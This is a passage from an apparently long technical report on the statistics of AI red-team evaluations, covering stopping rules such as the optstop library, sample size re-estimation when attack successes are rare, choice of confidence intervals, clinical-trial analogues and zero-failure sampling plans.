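|---|---|---|
| At one size fixed in advance | 1.96 | 246 |
| At any of 5 planned looks | 2.41 | 373 |
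| At any of 20 planned looks | 2.67 | 457 |
| After any run, variance-based sequence | 3.04 | 590 |
| After any run, simple formula | 8.1 | about 4,170 |

A design that allows stopping at any time therefore needs at least 2.4 times as many runs. It is a poor choice for an evaluator who only wants a margin of 5 points on a success rate, because the worst-case fixed design needs only 385 prompts whatever the rate is. Allowing stopping at any time makes more sense if the campaign may stop early for other reasons, such as a rate clearly above a safety limit.

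CELEUS illustrates the same trade-off. It scores a model on a large pool of test cases by combining betting-based intervals with a smaller model's predictions of which answers are wrong, and it concentrates grading on the cases where those predictions are likely to be wrong. In the simulations where Cer-Eval missed 16.1% of the time, CELEUS missed 2.1%. On three text classification and question-answering datasets, it needed 54% to 62% fewer graded cases than a standard betting method to reach a total interval width of 5 points.

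Even so, CELEUS needed between 3,156 and 5,840 graded cases, while a fixed-size random sample would need at most 1,537 for an ordinary confidence interval of the same width. CELEUS also uses the tested model's answers to every case in the pool, so it reduces the amount of grading but not the number of model runs. It could suit a red team that can generate responses cheaply but has to pay experts to read them, provided that the team needs to be able to stop at any time.

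Choosing test cases adaptively doesn't always help. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new model, then built confidence sequences from the chosen questions. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes produced narrower intervals. Prediction errors hurt the adaptive rules. The rules also gave some questions a very small chance of selection, which slowed them down because those questions need large weights when chosen.

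Computing a separate interval for each harm category also requires more runs. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows that, for J equally weighted categories, combining J separate confidence sequences gives an interval for the overall rate at least √J times as wide as a single pooled sequence does. With ten categories, the overall rate would need at least ten times as many runs for the same precision. A red team that only has to report the overall rate should draw prompts from the intended mix of categories and keep one sequence. Separate sequences are worth the extra runs if the team must report each category or may change the weights later.

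### How optstop decides when to stop

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute released optstop, a free Python library for stopping evaluations once their estimates are precise enough. It works with Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, and can stop a live evaluation or analyse a finished one. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method and its tests.

The intervals in optstop are Bayesian credible intervals rather than confidence intervals. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before the evaluation, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. By default, optstop uses a 97% credible interval, which contains 97% of the posterior probability.

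The evaluator first divides the evaluation into groups, usually one model on one task. For yes-or-no results, optstop then fits a hierarchical model, which estimates the success probability of each prompt and the distribution of those probabilities across the group:

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + τzᵢ

In this model, pᵢ is the success probability of prompt i, μ is the group's typical level, τ measures how much prompts differ, and zᵢ is a standard normal variable for each prompt. The left side, the logit, turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. The prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, which puts about 95% of its weight on rates between 5% and 95%. The prior for τ is exponential with mean 1.

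This model pulls the estimate for each prompt towards the rest of the group, most strongly for prompts with few runs, so one success in one run doesn't lead to an estimate of 100%. For the group, optstop reports the average of pᵢ over the prompts.

The evaluation can stop at two levels:

1. For each prompt, a simpler model estimates the success probability from that prompt's own runs. If the interval is narrow enough, optstop skips the prompt's remaining runs.
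2. After a set number of new runs in the group, optstop refits the hierarchical model. If the interval for the group average is narrow enough, it ends the whole group.

Each level has its own width threshold. A threshold of 0.05 means a total width of 5 percentage points, or 2.5 either way. At that threshold, even a prompt that succeeded every time would need about 60 runs to meet the first rule. In an evaluation with ten runs per prompt, the savings therefore come from the group rule.

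A second criterion, the stabilisation rule, covers intervals that shrink too slowly to reach the threshold. After each update, optstop fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths, 15 by default. It stops if the line is almost flat and the slope is not becoming steeper again. An evaluator who relies on this rule does not get the intended precision, because the rule only detects that the interval is shrinking slowly. Intervals always shrink slowly once a sample is large, even if they are still too wide for the decision.

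As a safeguard when the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, and makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict. With a threshold of 5 points, the actual interval must then be narrower than 1 point.

The library also handles continuous scores, for which it models the average score of each prompt. For ordered categories, such as grades from 0 to 10, it estimates the most common grade and stops when the estimate is precise and the results concentrate around that grade. If the grades are too spread out for this, it can stop once it has measured the spread precisely.

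### What the validation found

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 prompts with ten runs each, a threshold of 5 points and 97% intervals. The three yes-or-no settings used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems, with a success rate of about 5%, and GPT-4o on two question sets, with rates of about 50% and 83%. The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a writing benchmark and limited the length of its answers to vary its performance. Pilditch completed all of the roughly 2,000 runs in each setting, and the software recorded where it would have stopped.

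| Kind of score | Average share of runs saved | Range | Average change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 73% | 59% to 84% | 0.006 |
| Ordered categories | 75% | 57% to 92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 95% | 93% to 97% | 0.011 |

Across nine settings, optstop cut the number of runs by 81% on average, and the shortened evaluations differed from the full ones by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Pilditch compared the two sets of results prompt by prompt, six settings met a strict standard for equivalence and three were inconclusive. Pooling all nine gave an average difference of 0.0003, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.003.

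These figures partly reflect how oversized the original plan was. Pilditch calculated the estimates that simple fixed samples would have given at the sizes where optstop stopped. Over 100 random orderings, the average fixed-sample estimate was within 0.017 of the full result for yes-or-no scores and within 0.003 for continuous ones. A fixed sample of the right size would have saved just as many runs. The advantage of optstop is that the evaluator doesn't need to know that size beforehand, which would have been hard to guess because the savings ranged from 57% to 97%.

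The required precision also affects the savings. In a separate test on three tasks with 1,500 planned runs, optstop used 117 runs with a threshold of 20 points and 608 with a threshold of 5.

The order of the prompts could also matter, for example if a benchmark begins with its easiest questions. Pilditch replayed each of the nine settings in 15 random orders, and all 135 replays stopped early. The interval contained the full result in all 90 replays with yes-or-no or continuous scores, but in only 13 of the 45 with ordered categories, because the rule estimates the most common grade while the comparison used the average grade. A red team that reports average grades should therefore use the continuous version. It should also turn on random ordering, which is off by default in Inspect.

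The full results in these tests include the data from the shortened ones, so comparing the two cannot reveal an error they share. The stabilisation rule is also largely untested. It did not trigger in any of the nine settings, and Pilditch's separate test of it used a slope threshold 100 times looser than the default.

### The Bayesian argument and the 80% coverage

Pilditch argues that a Bayesian analysis needs no correction for repeated looks because of the stopping rule principle. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so two evaluators with the same prior and the same 500 results should draw the same conclusions, even if one planned 500 runs from the start and the other stopped when the interval became narrow.

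This is correct about the posterior, but it does not guarantee coverage at any particular true rate. If true rates varied across evaluations as the prior describes, 97% intervals would contain them 97% of the time on average, whatever the stopping rule. For a single model with an unusual rate, coverage can be much lower. The default prior gives a typical prompt only about a 0.1% chance of a success rate below 1%, although such rates are common in red teaming.

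The argument also requires a prior that does not depend on the data. The prompt-level model in optstop adjusts its prior to the observed success rate, and Pilditch acknowledges that the principle does not strictly apply there. *Game Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime Valid Inference SAVI* warns that the problems are especially severe for priors of this kind. In optstop, the adjusted prior has less influence as runs accumulate, and the more important group-level decisions use fixed priors.

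In Pilditch's own simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true success rate only about 80% of the time. The simulation generated yes-or-no results for 20, 50 or 100 prompts, with ten runs per prompt, at several true success rates. These sample sizes were fixed, so early stopping cannot explain the low coverage.

The choice of estimand probably explains most of the low coverage. optstop's interval describes the average over the prompts in the group, as for a fixed benchmark, but the simulation compared it with the rate in the wider population of prompts. The interval includes W/m, the variation between runs, but leaves out B, the variation between prompts. The two were equal in this simulation, so the interval was too narrow by a factor of √2. That alone would reduce the coverage of a 94% interval to about 82%, close to what Pilditch found.

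The gap grows with the intraclass correlation. At a correlation of 0.3 with ten runs per prompt, a 97% interval of this kind would contain the population rate only about 65% of the time. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new prompts can use the same fitted model to average over new prompts drawn from the estimated distribution, which gives a wider interval. The stopping rule should then use that interval too.

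### The low-rate experiment

Pilditch tested the low-rate safeguard separately, on synthetic yes-or-no data for 200 prompts with ten runs each. In the hardest case the nominal success rate was 1%, but by chance only 0.65% of the 2,000 generated results were successes.

| Factor applied to the interval's width | Runs before stopping | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguard) | 120 | 2.7% |
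| 5 (default) | 910 | 0.8% |

Without the safeguard, the estimate was about four times too high. A sample of 120 runs would contain about one success at this rate, so the prior, centred on 50%, still strongly influenced the estimate. Factors of 10 and 50 used between 1,590 and 1,920 runs and improved the estimate only slightly.

The experiment applied the safeguard whenever the estimated rate was below 10%, whereas the default limit is 1%. The estimate after 120 runs was 2.7%, so with the default limit the safeguard might not have switched on, and the evaluation could have stopped there. A red team that expects rare successes should raise the limit and choose a prior centred on a lower rate.

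To keep its calculations stable, optstop restricts the logit of each prompt's success probability to between −6 and 6. Whatever the prior, each probability, and therefore the average over the group, can't fall below about 0.25%. If attacks succeed once in 10,000 runs, the interval will never include the true rate, however many runs the evaluator adds.

### Other stopping rules for AI evaluations

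Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, adapt group sequential designs from clinical trials. After each batch, their software calculates intervals with Pocock's correction, and the evaluator can apply any of six rules. These allow the campaign to stop when

- the difference between two models is significant,
- the difference lies within a margin that makes the models practically equivalent,
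- the interval is narrow enough,
- the score is clearly above or below a threshold,
- a meaningful difference has become unlikely, or
- more data would barely improve the precision.

Arviv and colleagues tested the rules on existing results for 206 models that process both images and text. Reaching a half-width of 2.5 points took about 20% of the benchmark, and reaching 1.5 points took about half. They also compared 1,000 pairs of models. A fixed sample of 1,200 cases separated 55% of the pairs with 95% confidence, while the adaptive method separated 76%. The adaptive method could continue through the whole benchmark of about 14,400 cases for difficult pairs, so the difference mainly shows that 1,200 cases were too few for those pairs.

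The method assumes that results are independent and that the number of looks is fixed in advance. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons when ranking several models, to keep the study simple. A red team would need to add that correction.

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a simpler rule for evaluating AI programming tools. The evaluator starts with a minimum number of executions, then adds one at a time until an ordinary 95% interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. The method does not correct for repeated looks at the data. Ortin illustrated it with two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and treated each pass through the full set as one observation. The target was a total interval width of 1 point. Testing stopped at the minimum of 30 passes for a Gemini model and after 67 for a Qwen model.

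The missing correction probably did little harm here, because the stopping rule depended only on the interval's width and the results of whole passes were fairly regular. With the Qwen model's final standard deviation, the ordinary formula would have given 64 passes. The same software would be riskier to use on individual prompts with yes-or-no results, or if the evaluator stopped once one model looked better. Its intervals also apply only to the 164 problems, not to programming in general.

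A different kind of rule stops when new data barely changes the estimate. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (Qu, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide how many examples people should label when checking a panel of AI judges. It measures how far the number of correct judges on each example is from the average, and stops when a new example barely changes a high percentile of these distances. One small change can easily happen by chance, so this is weaker evidence of precision than a narrow interval.

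| Method | When it stops | What it guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| optstop (Pilditch) | The credible interval is narrow, or has almost stopped shrinking | A narrow interval if the width rule triggers, but not its coverage | Nine settings, 57% to 97% of runs saved |
| Arviv and colleagues | Any of six rules applies at a planned look | Approximate coverage over all planned looks | 206 models, about 80% saved at ±2.5 points |
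| SafeLLM4SE (Ortin) | The ordinary interval is narrow | Nominal coverage at one fixed size only | Two models, stopped at 30 and 67 passes |
| *CELEUS* | The betting-based interval is narrow | Coverage whenever it stops | Three datasets, 54% to 62% fewer graded cases |
| Hsu and Shekhar | At any time | Coverage whenever it stops | Synthetic datasets, with uniform sampling sometimes best |

For a continuous score with a well-behaved distribution, an ordinary confidence interval and a reasonable minimum sample are usually enough if the evaluator stops only when the interval is narrow enough. An evaluator who also wants to stop when a result looks good or bad should use a few planned looks or a confidence sequence. The savings in the table cannot be compared because each was measured against a different plan or competing method.

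### How far current practice uses re-estimation

As of early December 2026, no published red-team campaign appears to have used sample size re-estimation in the clinical sense and under that name. Arviv and colleagues come closest statistically because they use both theory and software from clinical trials, but they stop early within a fixed maximum instead of recalculating a target. The other methods update their intervals so often that they don't need a separate recalculation. Most of this work also uses benchmarks of ordinary ability, on which models often succeed.

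Better stopping rules would not fix another weakness of red-team results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a measured rate of harm is a property of the combination of model, attack method, scoring rule, threat model and sampling procedure. A narrow interval around a low rate is therefore weak evidence of safety if the attack method would also have failed against a model known to be dangerous. The paper recommends measuring how often the method succeeds against such a model, which few evaluations report. Evaluators could fund that test with part of the budget they save by stopping once the estimate is precise enough.

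## Why the interim estimate fails when successes are rare

At low success rates, the variance p(1 − p) is almost equal to the rate p, so an evaluator has to estimate both from the same few successes. A first stage of ordinary size usually contains too few successes to do this reliably.

Low success rates can still matter because attackers can automate their attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten successes.

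### What 200 runs reveal at a rate of 0.1%

Suppose the true success rate is 0.1% and the evaluator starts with 200 different prompts, each run once. The chance that none of them succeeds is 0.999^200, or 82%.

The evaluator wants to know the rate to within half its value and can write this into the protocol in two ways. An absolute margin d is a number of percentage points, here 0.05. A relative margin r is a share of the rate, here 50%. The required numbers of runs are

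n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² for an absolute margin, and

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p) for a relative margin.

With the true rate, both formulas give about 15,350 runs. The table shows what they give with the interim estimate instead.

| Successes in the first 200 runs | Chance | Total for ±0.05 points | Total for ±50% of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0 | Undefined |
| 1 | 16% | 76,450 | 3,060 |
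| 2 | 1.6% | 152,130 | 1,520 |

With no successes, the estimated variance is zero. The absolute formula then gives a total of zero, so the campaign ends after the first stage. The relative formula divides by zero and gives no answer.

One lucky success causes the opposite error, raising the estimated rate to 0.5%, five times the true rate. The absolute formula then gives five times as many runs as needed, and the relative formula gives a fifth as many. An evaluator who stopped at the relative formula's 3,060 runs would have about four successes, counting the lucky one, and a margin of roughly ±100% instead of ±50%.

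The lowest nonzero success rate observable in 200 runs is 0.5%, so no first-stage result leads to the right total. The absolute formula gives an average of about 15,270 runs over many campaigns, but only because most stop at 200 and the rest continue past 76,000.

Re-estimation is much safer at the higher success rates found in some large red-teaming campaigns. Gray Swan, a company that ran a public red-teaming contest with the UK AI Security Institute, counted 1,640 successful attacks in 35,350 chats with one anonymous model, or 4.6%. At that rate, 200 independent runs would produce about nine successes on average and would almost never produce zero. If attacks succeeded one-fiftieth as often, the evaluator would again face the problem described above.

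### Counting successes instead of runs

The size of the error follows from the variance formula. If the estimated rate is wrong by a small amount, the estimated variance is wrong by about (1 − 2p) times that amount. The standard error of the estimated rate after n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying the two and dividing by the true variance gives, for rates below one half,

relative error of the variance ≈ (1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p)),

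which is close to 1/√(np) when p is small. Since np is the expected number of successes, a first stage has to be large in successes, and a large number of runs does not help by itself. Near p = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p almost vanishes, which is why re-estimating the variance works so well for mid-range rates.

For a continuous, normally distributed score, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is √(2/(n − 1)), or 32% after 20 runs, whatever the true variance is. When successes are rare, the same accuracy requires observing about ten of them, which takes about 10,000 runs if the success rate is 0.1%.

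The next table compares how large the first stage must be to estimate the variance with a standard error of 20% and how large the whole campaign must be to achieve a relative margin of 50%.

| True rate | Chance of no success in 200 runs | Relative error of the variance after 200 runs | First stage for a 20% error | Whole campaign for ±50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost 0 | 11% | 57 | 62 |
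| 5% | 0.004% | 29% | 426 | 292 |
| 1% | 13% | 70% | 2,425 | 1,521 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 223% | 24,925 | 15,351 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 707% | 249,925 | 153,649 |

When the success rate is 5% or lower, the first stage is larger than the campaign it is meant to plan. Estimating the rate to within a relative margin of 50% takes only about 15 successes, but estimating the variance with a 20% error takes about 25. By the time the evaluator knows the variance that precisely, they already have more than enough data to estimate the rate.

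Re-estimation becomes workable again if the final target is much stricter. A relative margin of 10% requires about 384 successes, so a first stage with 25 successes would use only 7% of the campaign. But at a success rate of 0.1%, the campaign would take about 384,000 runs, which is realistic only if runs and scoring are very cheap.

Clinical rules of thumb for pilot studies usually set a minimum number of patients. The protocol *Optimizing early child development for young children with non-anemic iron deficiency* cites a minimum of ten per treatment group and plans an internal pilot of 30 children. Those numbers are a reasonable basis for estimating the standard deviation of a developmental score, but they give no guidance on rare events. *Sample size requirements for pilot randomised controlled trials with binary outcomes* (Teare, Dimairo and colleagues, 2013) covers yes-or-no outcomes,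 with pilots of 10 to 150 patients and event rates of 10% to 50%. At a rate of 0.1%, even the largest of those pilots would show no events 86% of the time.

### Absolute and relative precision

Evaluators often ask for a margin of ±2.5 percentage points. At a true rate of 0.1%, the absolute formula gives a total of seven runs, all of which will almost certainly fail.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated how badly such plans perform. When the true success rate is 0.1% and the desired margin is ±4 points, the formula gives three runs, and the usual 95% interval contains the true rate 0.3% of the time. Assuming a rate of 50%, the worst case, raises the total to about 600 runs, but the interval still contains the true rate only 45% of the time, because more than half of such samples contain no successes.

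An interval this wide would be of little use even if its coverage were correct. An interval from 0% to 2.5% includes both a system that an attacker can expect to break after 40 tries and one that takes 1,000. With optstop's low-rate safeguard, a threshold of 5 points still allows an interval almost 1 point wide, about ten times a rate of 0.1%. *Optimal stopping*, the UK AI Security Institute's announcement of the software, explains that stopping is most dangerous at low rates because "a single rare success can be the whole point of the test".

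McGrath and Burke recommend relative margins of error between 10% and 50% for rare events. At a success rate of 0.1%, a 50% margin requires about 15,000 runs, and the usual interval has 93.3% coverage. Loosening the margin to 75% cuts the number of runs by more than half but lowers coverage to 90.4%.

A relative margin expresses what the evaluator wants to know, but it makes planning harder. An evaluator using an absolute margin can plan for the worst case, a success rate of 50%, but a relative margin has no worst case because the required number of runs grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. McGrath and Burke's formula also requires an anticipated rate, and they call choosing one an inherent practical challenge. They suggest that past experience may at least show whether the rate is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, a difference that changes the required number of runs tenfold.

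### Four intervals for no success and for one

Some of the trouble comes from the ordinary confidence interval, known as the Wald interval. Statisticians have several alternatives.

- The Wilson interval contains every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It leaves out a rate only if a result as low as the observed one, or as high, would have a probability below 2.5%.
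- The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its prior has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to the data.

| 95% interval | 0 successes in 200 runs | 1 success in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.48% to 1.48% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.88% | 0.09% to 2.78% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.83% | 0.01% to 2.75% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 1.25% | 0.05% to 2.31% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, the Wald interval misses the true rate whenever there are no successes, so its coverage after 200 runs is 18%. The other three intervals contain the true rate after zero or one success, so their coverage is 98%.

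Research on AI evaluations supports the same choice. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that a model may well get every question right or every question wrong in a small evaluation, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 yes-or-no results. Wilson intervals averaged 95.3% coverage and never fell below 90.8%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed data, averaged 82.5% and fell as low as 17%. It cannot estimate uncertainty when there are no successes, because every new sample also contains none.

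For a safety claim, the Clopper–Pearson interval is the most conservative of the four because its coverage is always at least 95%. The Jeffreys interval has a noticeably lower upper limit after no successes, which can be misleading. If the true rate were 1.3%, about 7% of campaigns would have no successes in 200 runs, and the Jeffreys upper limit for each would be 1.25%, below the true rate.

A better interval improves the report on the first 200 runs, but it does not determine how many more the evaluator should do. With the Wilson interval and a target margin of ±2.5 points, a campaign with no successes would stop after 73 runs. McGrath and Burke also found that the Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals perform similarly once a sample is large enough for a relative margin of 50%. The choice of interval matters most when the sample is too small for any of them to give a useful estimate.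 At a rate of 10%, for example, the Wilson interval has almost exactly the right coverage after 20 runs, but its average margin is 132% of the rate.

### Prior information and minimum sample sizes

Adding a prior keeps the estimated rate above zero, but when no run has succeeded, the recommended total depends on the choice of prior and the size of the first stage. With the Jeffreys prior, no successes in 200 runs gives an estimate of 0.5/201, or 0.25%, and the relative formula gives a total of 6,160 runs. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand, gives 3,090. If the first stage had 400 runs without a success, the Jeffreys total would double to about 12,300.

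Evidence from an earlier model is a better source. Suppose the previous model had ten successes in 10,000 runs, and the evaluator combines these results with the new ones. The table shows the total sample size needed for a relative margin of 50%, given the most likely first-stage result at each of three true rates.

| New model's true rate | Successes in the first 200 runs | Total from the formula | Total required |
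|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 13,050 | 1,520 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 15,660 | 15,350 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 15,660 | 153,650 |

The plan is almost perfect if the new model resembles the old one, but in that case the evaluator could have set it before the first run. If the models differ, the first stage barely corrects the old figure.

*Sample size re-estimation incorporating prior information on a nuisance parameter* (Mütze, Schmidli and Friede, 2017) examined this approach for trials with continuous outcomes. It combined the variances from earlier trials into a prior, updated the prior with the internal pilot, and recalculated the sample size. This improved on the traditional method when the old and new variances agreed. When the variances conflicted, the traditional method was generally better, even if the prior was mixed with a vague one to make it more robust.

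A robust prior combines the old model's record with a vague prior, and shifts weight to the vague prior when the new data look surprising. A first stage without successes shifts weight to the old record instead. If the evaluator starts with equal weight on the old record and a uniform prior, 200 failures raise the weight on the old record to about 99%. This happens even if the new model's true success rate is a tenth of the old model's, because 200 failures are unsurprising at either rate.

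Maeda and Hattori's upper confidence limit, which protects comparisons of continuous scores when the pilot is small, does not transfer easily to rare successes either. They designed it for very small studies, including a pancreatitis trial that recalculated its sample size from 12 patients. Their method works because the right confidence level depends on the size of the pilot, not on the unknown variance. When successes are rare and the margin is relative, a higher success rate increases the variance but reduces the total sample size needed. After no successes in 200 runs, the 80% upper limit is 0.8%, which gives a total of only 1,900. The cautious choice would be the lower limit, which is zero and gives no finite total.

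A minimum sample size at least prevents the campaign from ending after 200 failures. *An internal pilot design for prospective cancer screening trials* has a similar safeguard, which keeps the trial at its original size if the pilot contains only people with the disease or only people without it. At a success rate of 0.1%, a red team with this rule and a first stage of 200 attempts would fall back on its original guess 82% of the time.

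The right minimum also depends on the unknown rate. With 3,000 runs, the chance of seeing no successes is 5% if the true rate is 0.1%, but 74% if it is 0.01%. The evaluator therefore has to choose the lowest rate that matters. If that rate is 0.1%, the plan should allow for 15,350 runs from the start, and the interim data can then only justify stopping sooner. Zero-failure plans and other designs for rare successes also start by choosing such a rate.

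### When a few prompts account for most successes

The discussion so far assumes that every run uses a new prompt. Many red teams instead run each prompt several times, and successes often cluster in a few prompts, as in Freenor and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose the first stage has 20 prompts with ten runs each, and the overall success rate is again 0.1%. The table shows how the result depends on where the successes come from.

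| Source of the successes | Chance of no success in the first stage | Average estimate otherwise | Total runs for ±50%, ten per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 0.1% of the time | 82% | 0.55% | 15,350 |
| 1% of prompts succeed 10% of the time | 88% | 0.8% | 29,000 |
| 0.2% of prompts succeed half the time | 96% | 2.6% | 84,400 |
| 0.1% of prompts always succeed | 98% | 5.1% | 153,500 |

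The more concentrated the successes are, the more runs the campaign needs and the less likely the first stage is to reveal that need. In the third row, the true intraclass correlation is 0.5, but a first stage that misses the vulnerable prompts gives estimates of zero for the success rate and for the variance both between and within prompts. The evaluator then cannot calculate an intraclass correlation and may assume that the runs are independent.

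If the first stage includes one vulnerable prompt, it will typically show five successes in 200 runs, all from that prompt. The estimated rate is then 2.5%, and the relative formula gives about 310 prompts instead of the 8,440 that the evaluator needs. The five successes give little more information about the rate than one would, because they all depend on that one prompt being sampled. When successes are concentrated in this way, the relative error of the interim estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of vulnerable prompts. Reducing it to about 20% would take 25 vulnerable prompts, and the first stage would need 12,500 prompts to include that many on average.

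Pilditch acknowledges that optstop overstates the effective sample size by treating repeated runs as exchangeable. He adds that this affects how quickly the estimate converges but does not bias it. That is true on average over many campaigns, but in any one campaign of this kind the estimate will be either zero or many times too high.

Running 200 different prompts once each avoids the added uncertainty. The chance of no success is then 82% in all four rows, and the full campaign takes 15,350 runs. The evaluator cannot learn from this design how concentrated the successes are, but doesn't need to know that to estimate the average rate. After a success, the evaluator can rerun that prompt to learn how reliably it works, without adding the reruns to the estimate.

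### Low event rates and overdispersed counts in clinical trials

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they count events such as relapses or infections, because a few patients often have many more than the rest. They call counts overdispersed when the variance exceeds the mean. They often model such counts with the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + φμ², where μ is the average number of events per patient and φ measures how much patients' underlying rates differ.

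Friede and Schmidli, in *Blinded sample size reestimation with count data*, adapted blinded re-estimation to such outcomes, with applications in multiple sclerosis, where researchers count lesions on brain scans. In *Blinded Sample Size Reestimation with Negative Binomial Counts* (2010), they stress that planners are often unsure of both the event rate and the overdispersion, and that both are crucial to the sample size. The usual formula for the number of patients per group shows why:

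n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + 2φ) / [ln(μ₁/μ₂)]²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two groups' averages. When events are common, the three terms in the first pair of round brackets after the multiplication sign have similar sizes, and a modest pilot can estimate all of them. When events are rare, 1/μ₁ and 1/μ₂ become very large and change sharply with small errors in the rates. Estimating φ also becomes difficult, because overdispersion shows up only if some patients have two or more events.

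Xu and colleagues tested blinded re-estimation for counts averaging 2 and 1.5 events per patient, with an overdispersion φ of 0.6. Power was 74% with a pilot of five patients per group, 77% with ten and 80% with 50. Even the smallest pilot would contain about 18 events. A red team with a success rate of 0.1% would need about 18,000 runs to see that many. The overdispersion was also mild. If 0.2% of prompts succeed half the time and the others never do, φ is about 500.

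Earlier theory offered little support for such outcomes. Xu and colleagues note that an influential proof assumed the mean and variance have no functional relationship, which is false for both yes-or-no results and counts. Their own proof drops that assumption, but it describes what happens as the pilot grows large. It also requires a limit on the proportional change in sample size caused by a small change in the nuisance parameter. That limit becomes extremely loose at very low rates. For example, an increase of a tenth of a percentage point, from 0.1% to 0.2%, halves the number of runs that a relative margin requires.

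Konietschke, Friede and Pauly warn in *Analysis of over-dispersed count data with varying follow-up times* that negative binomial models assume the same overdispersion in every group, which is hard to verify in small trials. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the Type I error rose from 2.5% to about 2.9% when 30% of one group had a φ of 2 instead of 0.6. AI safeguards could easily create a difference like this, for example by blocking most attacks completely and leaving a few fully effective.

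Actual trials tend to use these methods when events are common. *Non-specific effects of rabies vaccine*, the protocol for a trial on common infections, schedules the re-estimate after 300 of about 430 participants. Its planners expected the control group to average two infections per person over 26 weeks, so the interim data should contain more than 400 events.

Another approach is to plan the number of events first, then divide it by the event rate to get the number of patients. *Sample size re-estimation without un-blinding for time-to-event outcomes in oncology clinical trials* simulated a trial that needed 45 events per group, with an interim look after 23. Its algorithm estimated the treatment effect without knowing who received which treatment, and overestimated it whenever there were fewer than 30 events per group. The lowest event rate in the simulation was 60%. At a 0.1% success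 rate, a red team would need 30,000 runs per system to reach 30 events.

In event-driven trials, the final analysis happens only after a planned number of events has occurred, so a wrong guess about the event rate changes how long the trial takes but has little effect on its power. *Blinded sample size reestimation in event‐driven clinical trials* (Friede, Pohlmann and Schmidli, 2019) applies re-estimation to such trials in multiple sclerosis. For repeated events, *Blinded continuous information monitoring of recurrent event endpoints with time trends* (2019) replaces the single interim look with continuous monitoring of how much information the trial has gathered.

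Sometimes researchers cannot collect enough events under any of these designs. *Propranolol for familial cerebral cavernous malformation (Treat_CCM)* describes a trial in a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels. About 10% of patients have a bleed or a related problem within two years. Showing that the drug halves this risk would take 834 patients, which the researchers considered unrealistic. They instead planned a 60-patient pilot, in which about six events would occur if the drug had no effect. They replaced the usual significance test with an 80% one-sided confidence interval, which could rule out a large benefit or provide what they call "a promising signal of activity".

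## Sampling plans for rare successes

When successes are rare, an evaluator can use a sampling plan that does not depend on an estimated variance. The evaluator decides in advance what success rate would be too high, or how many successes to wait for, and the plan determines when to stop. The table compares three of these plans for a system with a true success rate of 0.1%, using a new prompt for every run.

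| Plan | When it stops | Average runs | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure plan | At the first success, or after 2,995 runs without one | 950 | The rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Inverse binomial sampling | At the 16th success | 16,000 | An estimate of the rate to within about ±50% |
| Wald's sequential test | When the data favour one of two rates by 19 to 1 | 4,900 | A choice between 0.05% and 0.2% |

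### Zero-failure plans

The name comes from reliability engineering, where engineers test a component and accept it only if it never fails. In red teaming, a successful attack counts as the failure. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit L, the evaluator needs enough runs that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

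n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L)

A limit of 1% requires 299 runs, a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995, and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the number of runs by dividing 3 by the limit. These limits are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end, so bringing that end down to 0.1% would take 3,688 runs.

The plan needs relatively few runs, but safe systems often fail it. With 2,995 runs, a system whose true rate is half the limit passes only 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. A developer can make safe systems more likely to pass by allowing a few successes and running more prompts. With one success allowed, the same claim requires about 4,740 runs, and a system at a tenth of the limit passes 92% of the time.

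The evaluator has to choose the allowed number of successes beforehand. Suppose a team plans 2,995 runs and allows no successes, but extends the campaign to 4,740 runs if it sees one, and claims the bound if no more occur. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

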